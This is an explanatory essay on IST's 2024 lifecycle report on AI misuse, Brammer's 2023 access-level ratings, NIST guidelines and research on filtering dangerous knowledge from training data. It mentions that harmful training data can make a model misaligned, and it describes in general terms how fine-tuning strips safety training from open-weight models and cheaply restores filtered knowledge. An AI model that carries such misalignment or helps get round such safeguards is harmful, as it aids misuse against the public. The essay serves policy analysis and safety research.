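# "A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction" (IST, 2024) and Zoë Brammer's part in it

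## Where the report came from and what Zoë Brammer contributed

In June 2024, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, published *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*, a report by Louie Kangeter, an AI policy associate there, on how to reduce the deliberate misuse of artificial intelligence. Kangeter divides the life of an AI model into seven stages, from collecting training data to monitoring after release, and proposes measures against misuse at each. He also considers how well those measures work when a developer lets outsiders download the model. He wrote the report for policymakers and regulators. Experts had repeatedly told IST that officials needed a general understanding of AI and of the goals behind any particular remedy.

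Kangeter acknowledges two funders. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy concerned with AI and data science, paid for the project to continue. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supports IST's work on AI in cybersecurity.

### Who gets credit for the 2024 report

Kangeter is the only named author. He thanks five people as "contributors and editors": Chloe Autio, Zoë Brammer, Vaishnavi J, Jeffrey Ladish and Mariami Tkeshelashvili. They belonged to a larger working group, some of whose members took part anonymously. The acknowledgments don't describe what each of the five did, so an outsider cannot tell whether Brammer drafted passages, commented on them or mainly spoke in meetings. Kangeter adds that group members do not necessarily endorse everything in the text, so quoting a recommendation from the 2024 report as Brammer's opinion would be a mistake.

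The launch webinar on 17 June 2024 fits these credits. IST's page for it, *AI Risk Busters* (2024), introduces Kangeter as the report's author and does not list Brammer among the speakers. Tkeshelashvili moderated, and Steve Kelly, IST's chief trust officer, gave the introduction. Kangeter's fellow panelists came from the Brookings Institution, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the company Osavul.

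Her main contribution came six months earlier, with a report of her own on which Kangeter builds.

### The terms both reports use

Both reports are about foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that people build many different applications on. A developer trains such a model on a great deal of data, adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with the weights, the code to run them, and enough computing power can use the model without asking its developer.

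Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a trained model. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone else with the weights can use it to undo that training.

A hosted model stays on its developer's servers. Users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model requests and receive its answers. The developer can filter those requests, log them and cut off users who abuse the service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer has none of these controls over a copy on someone else's machine.

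### The 2023 access report

In *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023), Brammer asked how the degree of access to a foundation model changes the danger it poses to individuals, groups and society. In public debate at the time, people mostly described models as either "open" or "closed". Brammer thought these terms were too crude because a developer can share any combination of a model's parts with any set of users.

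*IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023), IST's announcement of 13 December, names Brammer as the author and describes six months of work: research by IST staff, interviews with experts, a survey of AI laboratories, think tanks and academic institutions, and a series of closed working-group meetings. It also names fifteen contributors. Brammer and three of these contributors (Autio, Vaishnavi J and Ladish) were among the five people Kangeter thanked in 2024, so four of the five had already worked on the first report.

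Brammer sorted the dangers of AI into six categories:

- a "race to the bottom", in which developers cut corners on safety to release models sooner
- malicious use, the deliberate use of AI to harm people or society
- capability overhang, her term for abilities in a model that its developers did not foresee
- compliance failure, where developers or users ignore the rules and safeguards meant to govern a model
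- taking the human out of the loop, where a model makes decisions and acts on them without a person checking
- reinforcing bias, where flawed data or design entrenches existing prejudice and inequality

She then defined seven levels of access and rated each risk category at each level. Only the ratings for malicious use matter for the later report.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Malicious-use rating |
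|---|---|---|
| 0: Fully closed | Nothing | Low |
| 1: Paper publication | A technical paper about the model, sometimes with details of its training and code | Low |
| 2: Query API access | The outputs of a hosted model | Low-medium |
| 3: Modular API access | The outputs of a hosted model, with some information about its components or training | Medium |
| 4: Gated downloadable access | A download, after an application or registration | Medium-high |
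| 5: Non-gated downloadable access | A download for anyone, without tracking or terms of use | Medium-high |
| 6: Fully open access | Every component, weights included, free to download | High |

Her reasoning depends on how much skill and money a wrongdoer needs. At Levels 0 and 1, they would have to build or reconstruct a model, which takes a great deal of both. A published paper mainly helps people in a narrow range of ability, who can apply its findings but could not have discovered them themselves. At Level 2, a user can try jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past the model's safeguards. Level 3 gives more insight into how the model works, which makes it somewhat easier to copy or reverse-engineer.

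The rating goes up again once people can download the model. Brammer gives Levels 4 and 5 the same rating because she doubts that registration stops much. Developers may learn from it who took a copy, but copies leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights were online a week after it began taking requests.

For Level 6, she cites an experiment by Pranav Gade and colleagues, who removed the safety fine-tuning from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a later Meta model, for less than $200. This is the strongest evidence in her discussion of malicious use. It is good evidence that releasing weights defeats one kind of safeguard, but much weaker evidence that Level 6 is more dangerous than Level 5. The attack needs little besides the weights, so it would work equally well on a Level 4 or Level 5 model if the download included them. Brammer's definition of those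 levels leaves that possible, because it says the developer holds back some components, "such as the model's training datasets or model weights".

The other ratings mostly look like the considered judgement of a well-informed group. Brammer writes that she relied "on occasion" on experts' collective judgement where research was missing, and that she marks the places where she did so. These include the ratings for capability overhang and for taking the human out of the loop. Her malicious-use ratings are not marked, but the only measurements she cites for them come from the Llama experiment, and she describes the whole grid of ratings as the result of many rounds of debate and revision. A rating such as "medium" is not backed by a count of incidents, or by a test of what attackers managed to do at one level that they could not do at the level below. In *Announcing New Philanthropic Support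 for IST's AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024), IST called the conclusions preliminary.

The ratings also cover only risk. Brammer lists benefits of wider access, including outside scrutiny of models and competition with a handful of large companies, but leaves them out of the grid. She also sets aside the question of whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. A "high" at Level 6 is therefore not a finding that developers should never release a model openly.

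Greater access affects the six categories of risk differently. The risk of reinforcing bias moves up and down, and she rates it highest at Level 2, where a hosted model passes its bias on to a very large number of users. The risks of malicious use, compliance failure, capability overhang and taking the human out of the loop all rise with access overall. Of these four, malicious use is the only one she rates above low at Levels 2 and 3, where outsiders use a model that stays on its developer's servers. By her account, then, keeping a model hosted reduces misuse but does not prevent it.

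### What Kangeter took from Brammer

Brammer ended by promising that the next phase of the project would look for the most effective ways to reduce risk. Kangeter's report is that next phase for one of her six categories, malicious use. He chose it citing her finding that malicious use gets worse as access widens, and suggested that later work could treat the other five categories the same way.

He kept her division of malicious use into five kinds, crediting it to the 2023 report in a footnote:

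- fraud and other crime, for example with AI-written messages that trick children or the elderly
- the undermining of social cohesion and democratic processes, through targeted disinformation
- human rights abuses, such as a government's surveillance of minorities and dissidents
- disruption of critical infrastructure, mainly by cyberattack
- conflict between states

He also kept the seven access levels, and uses them when he asks what openness does to his proposed measures.

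A third borrowing is the pair of terms "upstream" (arising in or acting on a model's development) and "downstream" (its release and use), which Kangeter uses to sort both risks and measures. Both words were in Brammer's report a month before the January 2024 meeting at which, by his account, the working group converged on the idea. She used them in a section on where each risk comes from. She labelled malicious use a downstream risk, since users drive it, and expected the distinction to become important once people began designing remedies. The 2024 report extended the terms to the remedies themselves. Brammer did not claim to have coined them. She wrote that "we adopted" them after the question of a risk's origin came up during the project.

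Kangeter simplified the scheme slightly when he adopted it. Brammer had classed taking the human out of the loop as both an upstream and a downstream risk, because the developer's design choices and a user's later changes can each cause it. Kangeter gives it as an example of a downstream risk. The difference does not affect his main subject, malicious use, which both reports class as downstream.

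### The citation by NTIA

Brammer's report reached the US government before Kangeter's appeared. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to consult the public on powerful foundation models with widely available weights and report back with recommendations. NTIA requested comments in February 2024. Withers (2024) responded for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, and used the term "open-weight" for these models.

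NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* cites Brammer by name in two footnotes. The first cites her and an earlier paper by Irene Solaiman on degrees of release to support the point that developers can fine-tune newly public models with widely available computing. The second cites only Brammer, for the more pointed claim that available weights, together with the falling amount of computing needed for fine-tuning, "create opportunities for malicious actors".

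The citations show that officials had her report available when they framed the question, but not that they agreed with her ratings. In the same document, NTIA described the benefits of open models at some length and asked the public how the risks of available weights compare with those of closed models, which is close to the question Brammer meant her levels to answer.

### Brammer's posts at IST and Google DeepMind

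Brammer held several posts at IST. Her contributor page at Tech Policy Press, *Zoë Brammer*, lists her as a senior analyst for cyber and information operations. Dark Reading's *Zoë Brammer* lists her as an associate in the same field, the lead researcher for IST's Ransomware Task Force, and a manager of the institute's projects on open source AI and open source software security. Her open source work may help explain why the 2023 report opens its history of access to AI with the older arguments over open source software.

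IST now lists her as a former staff member. Its profile, *Zoë Brammer*, gives her title as Senior Associate for Cybersecurity and Emerging Technologies and includes the AI Foundation Model Access Initiative, the programme behind both reports, among her projects.

She moved from IST to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The AI Summit London's *Zoë Brammer*, a speaker page, describes her as a public policy manager there who helps develop the company's policy positions and its dealings with governments, and lists senior associate at IST as her previous job. SXSW London's *Zoë Brammer* gives her title as Strategic Foresight Manager, and the Foresight Institute's *Zoë Brammer* says her foresight work focuses on AI for science. None of these profiles dates the move, so it is unclear whether she worked at IST or Google DeepMind when Kangeter's report came out in June 2024.

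## How the report matches misuse to stages of a model's life

Kangeter argues that a measure against misuse works only if it is designed for a particular stage of a model's life. He first sorts risks and measures by whether they belong to a model's development or its use. He then assigns each measure to one of seven stages and asks that it follow five principles.

### Upstream and downstream

Kangeter applies Brammer's terms "upstream" and "downstream" to measures as well as risks. Upstream measures change how the developer builds, trains and tests the model. Downstream measures deal with its release, fine-tuning by outsiders, applications companies build on it, and user behaviour.

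A downstream risk can have an upstream remedy, and vice versa. Fraud is a downstream risk because a criminal commits it with a finished model. But the criminal needs a model that can and will write, say, a convincing fake message from a bank. As an upstream remedy, the developer can test for this before release and train the model to refuse. The developer can also watch for accounts that request such messages in bulk, which is a downstream remedy.

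Kangeter reports that his working group liked these terms because members thought policymakers would find them easy to follow, and that a technical question about where a risk arises would leave less room for emotion and bias. Members also thought that focusing on upstream risks could help identify which harms the developer of an open model could have foreseen, and a lawsuit against the developer may depend on that. This legal argument has little bearing on the report's own subject, malicious use, which is a downstream risk.

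Kangeter admits that the split is as reductive as "open" versus "closed", a distinction Brammer had found too crude. The seven stages add some of the missing detail.

### The seven stages

1. **Data collection and preprocessing:** gathering raw data and cleaning it for training.
2. **Model architecture:** choosing the algorithms and the structure of the model.
3. **Model training and evaluation:** teaching the model from the data, then testing it on data it has not seen.
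4. **Model deployment:** putting the trained model where people or other software can reach it, with the servers and APIs this requires.
5. **Model application:** building software that uses the model for particular tasks.
6. **User interaction:** designing the interfaces through which people use that software.
7. **Ongoing monitoring and maintenance:** tracking how the model performs, fixing problems and updating it.

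Kangeter defines the first three stages as upstream and the other four as downstream. He labels each measure as technical or policy and tags it with the kinds of misuse it might reduce. A technical measure changes the system itself, while a policy measure usually gives developers a reason to make such changes or helps protect users.

These definitions would suit almost any hosted software product, but they fit open-weight models less well. Kangeter says downstream measures should address fine-tuning by third parties, but none of the seven definitions mentions it. His definition of deployment covers servers and APIs, not publishing weights for download. Anyone applying the method to an open-weight model therefore has to decide which stages include the release of its weights and third-party fine-tuning, which are among the most important events in its life. Kangeter himself departs from the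 seven stages when he discusses openness, referring to "testing and validation" and "maintenance and governance", which are not on his list.

### The five principles

Kangeter's principles came out of long discussions with the working group:

- Balance innovation against caution.
- Share responsibility among policymakers, developers, users and civil society.
- Keep models accurate, without censoring or altering facts to make their answers more agreeable.
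- Regulate only in ways that are technically feasible.
- Keep oversight continuous, and revise the rules as the technology changes.

Hardly any proposal would fail the first two principles, but the ones on accuracy and feasibility are more demanding. A developer who fought election disinformation by making a model give false but soothing answers would break the accuracy principle, and a law requiring developers to supervise every downloaded copy of their models would break the feasibility principle. Kangeter explains how the lifecycle method as a whole fits each principle, but he does not go through the measures one by one or list any that the group rejected, so it is hard to tell how much the principles influenced which measures were chosen.

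"A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction" advises leaving a gap where no effective measure exists for a stage, rather than filling it with "superficial or redundant measures". The user interaction stage therefore lists only one measure, prosecuting criminals under existing law.

This is a good rule, but Kangeter applies it unevenly. His tables contain 24 entries but only 19 different measures. Whistleblower protection appears at three stages, and three other measures appear at two each. Four of the five entries for the last stage describe parts of one system for reporting misuse. Some of this repetition is reasonable, since an employee might discover wrongdoing at any point. But a measure that belongs at three stages fails his test of an effective measure, which is that it be narrowly tailored to one.

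### The five kinds of misuse

Before proposing measures, Kangeter studies the five kinds of misuse he took from Brammer. For each, he describes how people did such harm before AI, how they use AI for it now, and what they might do next. He assumes that wrongdoers fit new tools into old habits, so the history helps predict where AI will matter, but he warns that such predictions are very uncertain. The table gives examples from his account, which runs to mid-2024.

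| Kind of misuse | Before AI | Present use | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and other crime | Identity theft, Ponzi schemes, mail and telephone scams | In 2019, criminals cloned a company head's voice and got $240,000 from a UK employee | Scams tailored to each victim's personal data |
| Damage to democratic processes | Propaganda, censorship, ballot stuffing | A robocall in a voice like President Biden's urged New Hampshire residents not to vote in a 2024 primary | Mass disinformation, and deepfakes timed for elections |
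| Human rights abuses | Informants, intercepted post, secret police | Facial recognition cameras track Uyghurs in China | Constant surveillance and automatic censorship |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Bombing of railways and bridges, blockades | A Russian military intelligence group used AI tools for general support of its cyber operations | AI that learns a power grid's weak points and coordinates an attack |
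| State conflict | Espionage, leaflets, radio propaganda | A UN panel reported that an autonomous drone hunted retreating forces in Libya | Drone swarms and personalised propaganda |

The evidence for present use varies widely in quality. Some of the most useful comes from Microsoft's threat analysts, who named state-backed groups and described what they did with language models. A North Korean group, for example, used them to draft content for phishing campaigns against experts on the country. This is misuse by real adversaries, but it doesn't establish how much the models helped them. Other entries don't mention any use of AI. Under the current state of infrastructure attacks, for example, Kangeter describes an Iranian-linked attack on US water facilities and a Chinese group's preparations for sabotage.

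### Three weak pieces of evidence

The report cites a 1,265 percent rise in phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Kangeter offers this figure as evidence that "AI-generated phishing emails and messages have surged". Seven pages later, the report describes it, without a footnote, as a rise of over 1,200 percent in "AI-powered phishing".

The figure comes from SlashNext (2023), a company that sells protection against phishing. It covers the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023 and counts malicious messages whether or not AI was used to write them. SlashNext's chief executive linked the rise to AI mainly by its timing, saying that growth on this scale around the launch of ChatGPT was "not a coincidence". The company also said its research had found criminals using such tools, but did not say what share of the messages they had written with them.

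The total is also hard to interpret. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) pointed out that SlashNext did not disclose how many messages it had scanned, so an outsider can't tell how much of the increase comes from more phishing and how much from more scanning or better detection.

Figures from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, show nothing close to a fourteenfold rise. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* for the fourth quarter of 2022 gave 1,350,037 attacks for that quarter, but the next edition gave 888,585 for the same quarter. The edition for the third quarter of 2023, when SlashNext's period ended, gave 999,956. Phishing fell by 26 percent or rose by 13 percent, depending on the starting figure. The comparison is indirect, because APWG counts phishing websites and a single site can appear in a huge number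 of emails. Even so, SlashNext's number is not a sound measure of phishing in general, let alone of phishing by AI.

Kangeter makes a different sort of mistake with DeepLocker, malware that stays inactive until it recognises its intended victim. He uses it as his example of how the use of AI "by bad actors" to evade defences "has emerged as a potent threat", but, as he says in the same sentence, IBM researchers created it. His footnote dates their work to 2003, though the link leads to slides from the 2018 edition of Black Hat, a security conference. DeepLocker was a demonstration of what an attacker could build, so it belongs in the outlook for infrastructure attacks rather than in the account of what bad actors were already doing.

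The third example concerns predictive policing, where software forecasts the places and times of crimes. Under human rights abuses, Kangeter reports that a Geolitica product was right in less than half a percent of 23,631 forecasts. He doesn't mention that all of them were for one town, Plainfield, New Jersey. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared forecasts from February to December 2018 with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type during the right shift. Many crimes go unreported, so the true rate may have been somewhat higher, but the product plainly performed badly.

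The analysis documents a product that did not work. A Plainfield police captain told The Markup that he did not believe the department had used it much, "if at all". Bad forecasts can still do harm, since they may send officers where they have no reason to be. In an earlier investigation covering 38 cities, The Markup also found that the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That finding is much closer to a human rights concern, but it fits Brammer's category of reinforcing bias better than malicious use, which requires someone to intend the harm. Geolitica's product was also a specialised forecasting program, not a foundation model, so measures aimed at foundation models would not have applied to it.

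### Marginal risk

Better examples would still not settle how much harm AI makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This added harm is called marginal risk. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a set of draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits its scope to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces".

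NIST asks developers to assess the risk of misuse before they train a model. They begin with a threat profile, which sets out who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, and which of those tasks the model would help with. They then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the result with what the same people could do using other models or ordinary digital tools. They also allow for obstacles that a model doesn't remove, such as the difficulty of obtaining dangerous materials.

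The cloned voice in the UK fraud shows why the baseline matters. Criminals were impersonating executives and suppliers by email long before they could clone voices. The FBI put losses from this kind of fraud at $51 billion between October 2013 and December 2022, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024), and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. To find the marginal risk of voice cloning, one would need to know whether the calls succeed more often than emails, bring in more money, or let less skilled criminals take part. Kangeter describes the old pattern and the new incident but doesn't compare them on these points.

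His method therefore only partly shows how much a model helps criminals. The historical sections supply a baseline, which many discussions of AI risk lack. But comparing the world before and after AI doesn't isolate a particular model's effect on what criminals can do, because other things change in the meantime. For example, phishing fell in the second quarter of 2023, and APWG attributes part of the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that phishers had used heavily to get free domain names. Someone looking only at dates could have attributed the drop to AI, which had little to do with it.

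Kangeter could not have followed NIST's guidelines, because the first draft came out in July 2024, a month after his report. His evidence is also good enough for a modest purpose, since one well-documented fraud proves that a kind of misuse happens and suggests where someone might have stopped it. Deciding which of his 19 measures deserve funding or legal force would require estimates of marginal risk, which the report doesn't include.

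### IST's letter to NIST

IST tried to bring the lifecycle method into the NIST guidelines. NIST invited comments on a second draft until 15 March 2025. It said in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that it had put more stress on marginal risk and adapted the text to open models. IST replied on 14 March with a letter from Steve Kelly, its chief trust officer, which it published as *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

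Kelly recommended that NIST reconsider its picture of the AI lifecycle, which it had taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's stages overlap and need not occur in order. Kelly argued that this makes it harder to aim a measure at the right stage, and he offered Kangeter's seven stages as a closer match to how companies build and release AI. Like IST, the research institute IAPS wanted a clearer sequence, and in its comments on the first draft it had asked NIST to arrange the objectives in the order of a model's life.

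A fixed sequence makes it easier to assign work, but several of the measures in Kangeter's own tables would not stay in one stage, which is a reason for NIST to keep some overlap. NIST says that three of its seven objectives (planning, protecting the model from theft, and disclosing how a developer manages risk) may apply throughout the lifecycle, so it doesn't have to list them again at each point.

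Kelly's other main proposal, a new Practice 6.6, addresses a bigger gap by having developers keep checking whether their measures against misuse work. They would record the misuse they caught and the misuse they at first missed, find out why measures failed, improve them, and share the lessons with other companies. NIST already advised developers to establish that a safeguard is effective before relying on it, and Practice 6.6 would have continued that testing under real conditions. It would also have produced the kind of evidence missing from the 2024 report, where Kangeter supports each measure with about a sentence of reasoning and no results.

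NIST does not appear to have finished the guidelines, and Practice 6.6 remains a suggestion. In mid-2026 NIST's website still showed AI 800-1 only as a second draft, although the agency had already issued later documents in the series, including AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models.

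## Measures before release: data, architecture, training and testing

Kangeter lists ten different measures for the three stages before release. They fill twelve entries, eight policy and four technical, because whistleblower protection and privacy-preserving techniques each appear twice. He does not sort them by who would have to act, so the last column of this table is an interpretation of his wording.

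| Measure | Stage | What it asks | How it should hinder misuse | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of dataset sources (policy) | Data | Large labs reveal where their training data came from | Discourages the use of data from unethical sources | Government requires it, developers publish |
| Data validation (technical) | Data | Remove anomalous or suspicious data before training | Keeps malicious data from changing the model's behaviour | Developer |
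| Privacy-preserving techniques (technical) | Data, architecture | Train without exposing sensitive data | Leaves less private data for fraud or surveillance | Developer |
| Research roundtables (policy) | Architecture | Verified researchers from labs, universities and American startups share good practice | Spreads secure ways of building AI | Government or another convener |
| Security standards (policy) | Architecture | Leading labs guard closed models against theft | Keeps models from hostile states and saboteurs | Government sets them, labs comply |
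| Grants (policy) | Architecture | Money or computing power for joint work on secure AI | Rewards the sharing of secure methods | Government or another funder |
| Whistleblower protection (policy) | Architecture, training | Legal protection and rewards for people who report unethical or malicious use of AI in an organisation | Brings hidden misuse to light | Government |
| Security audits (policy) | Training | Regular audits and trial break-ins of training systems | Finds weaknesses before attackers do | Government mandates them, developers submit |
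| Bug bounties (policy) | Training | Pay people who find weaknesses | Gives more people a reason to look | Developer |
| Red teaming (technical) | Training | Simulate misuse and fix what it reveals | Improves defences against real attacks | Developer |

On this reading, seven of the twelve entries need a government or another outside body to act first, and a developer could adopt the other five on its own. Bug bounties are the odd case because Kangeter labels them policy, but a company needs no new law to pay for bug reports.

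### What the data measures miss

Data validation is meant to catch harmful data, such as text planted online that would teach a model to misbehave, so that the developer can remove it before training. But Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

The two privacy techniques Kangeter names protect the people whose data a developer uses, but they don't limit what a fraudster can do with the finished model. Federated learning trains a model across many devices or organisations without collecting their data in one place. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs.

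None of the twelve entries proposes removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. Validation would let through a sound scientific paper on how a virus spreads, because the paper is neither anomalous nor suspicious, yet it might help someone make a weapon. Kangeter comes closest in his later discussion of openness, where he calls for training data free from "bias or malicious content", but the best evidence for removing dangerous knowledge appeared only after his report.

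### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Developers can leave documents on a dangerous subject out of pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

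Their filter has two steps. A keyword list clears more than 90 percent of the documents, and a small text classifier checks the rest. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training the model. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining set.

To measure the effect, they used a multiple-choice test of harmless facts related to biological threats. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

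The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on biological threats. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred.

That is a large improvement, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one run of the attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs roughly $50. The Llama attack that Brammer cited was also cheap, so neither safeguard is much of a financial obstacle.

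O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle. The documents and questions they used cost over $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous text would take rarer expertise. This argument is reasonable for a lone attacker who starts from nothing, but it is weaker once anyone has done the work, because they can share the result. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person's fine-tuned copy can give many others a model without safeguards.

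The argument also fails where the missing data is public, as it is for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, on data that excluded viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known biological models, have used the same kind of safeguard. In the largest model tested, with 3 billion parameters, filtering made predictions about mutations in viral proteins worse but did not change those for other proteins. Most of the decline was in predictions for retroviruses, and there was almost none for the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most $79.

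Two other experiments suggest that filtering could become more effective. Both use medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which lets a developer keep the harmless parts of a mixed text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models also still learned to refuse medical questions, which addresses the worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

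Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the training data. Every 50 training steps, they also take one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, so that the model predicts medical text less well. Their model with about 1 billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to match one trained on unfiltered data, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in their largest. But 2 million tokens is less than a hundredth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, so an attacker could easily do this much fine-tuning.

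All of these models are small by commercial standards, and there is little evidence on larger ones. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering for harmful content, but none says exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites one test on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, that found the filter ineffective. Some developers filter mainly for other things. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and plan to add filters for individual harms later.

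Filtering also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the expense of screening huge datasets, sorting errors, and damage to the quality of the remaining data. It still describes filtering as promising, including for open-weight models.

Filtering the training data offers little against the fraud and disinformation that Kangeter describes. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can be rude or obliging without any special knowledge. Writing scam emails is closer to toxicity in this respect, since any model that can write a convincing business letter can also write a scam email.

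Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data would help prevent cyberattacks on infrastructure, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The evidence for filtering is strongest for biological weapons, which Kangeter does not mention in any of his five definitions. Filtering would therefore fill a gap in his data stage, but the danger it best addresses is mostly outside his list.

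A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the relevant passage, the models answered questions about biological threats well. Adding circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles how a model processes harmful material, largely stopped this. But no combination of defenses they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They point out that when such passages are easy to find with a search engine, the model may add little to what a person could already do.

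### EU rules on disclosing training data

The European Union has made disclosure of dataset sources a legal requirement through the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. This duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). Kangeter wanted the rule to cover only large labs, but the EU also applies it to smaller ones and to models under open-source licences.

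Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider must name its main datasets and describe what it took from the web, including a list of the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Providers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources or the individual works. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

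These summaries serve Kangeter's stated aim of letting the public see where data came from, but they were not designed to prevent misuse. The European Commission mainly wants them to help copyright holders and people whose personal data a company has used, though it adds that researchers could use them to study a model's risks. Providers must describe how they removed illegal content, but virology papers are legal, so a company could apparently comply in full without saying whether it filtered out dangerous biology. Outsiders would need that information to judge this safeguard.

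Compliance was slow at first. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation report that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

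### An architecture stage with little architecture

Kangeter lists five entries at the architecture stage. Four are about institutions (roundtables, security standards, grants and whistleblower protection), and the fifth, privacy, is about how a developer handles data. The only measure in his tables with "model architecture" in its name is a system for detecting anomalies, which he lists under deployment.

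A better candidate for this stage would be to build the model so that its developer can remove dangerous knowledge later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one such method. During training, it concentrates knowledge of one subject in a particular set of parameters, which the developer then erases. In a test on a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more knowledge of biology than data filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. It also worked better when some documents were mislabeled, which is common in large datasets.

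Maiwald and colleagues see a further advantage in ending up with two models, one for the public and a complete one that the developer might offer only to trusted users. The complete model could suit a biology lab with a legitimate need for the knowledge missing from the public one, but it would also be more dangerous, and the developer would have to guard it.

The roundtables and grants both aim to spread good practice. It is hard to say whether this reduces misuse, but such meetings can produce usable results. For example, Tse and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, drew on workshops in Paris and Shanghai for their guidance on releasing open-weight models. Kangeter would have spread best practice only through "the American AI ecosystem". This is a serious limit, because someone who wants to misuse a model can download one from any country.

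### Lab security

The argument for security standards is that anyone who steals a hosted model's weights effectively has an open-weight model. Kangeter applies the standards only to closed systems, so they don't address models whose developers release the weights. They would still protect those models from tampering by intruders during training.

Audits and trial break-ins show whether a lab's security works in practice. They belong with the standards, although Kangeter puts the two at different stages. He gives little detail on either and doesn't say how capable an attacker labs should be able to withstand. That omission matters because he justifies the standards partly by the risk of conflict between states, and a lab that can keep out ordinary criminals may not be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

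NIST's draft guidelines, which also cover theft, are voluntary, so much depends on the companies' own rules. O'Brien and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic activated its "Safety Level 3" protections for Claude Opus 4, which include tighter security for the weights. The company did so because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic wrote the standard itself and decided when it applied. Under a legal requirement of the kind Kangeter proposes, companies would at least no longer write the standard themselves.

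The bug bounties are the vaguest of the security entries. Kangeter wants them to expose "weaknesses in known methodologies", which could mean flaws in a lab's software or ways of tricking its models. These need different programmes, because a software flaw usually has a definite fix, while a trick that a developer has blocked may still work with slightly different wording.

### Whistleblower protection

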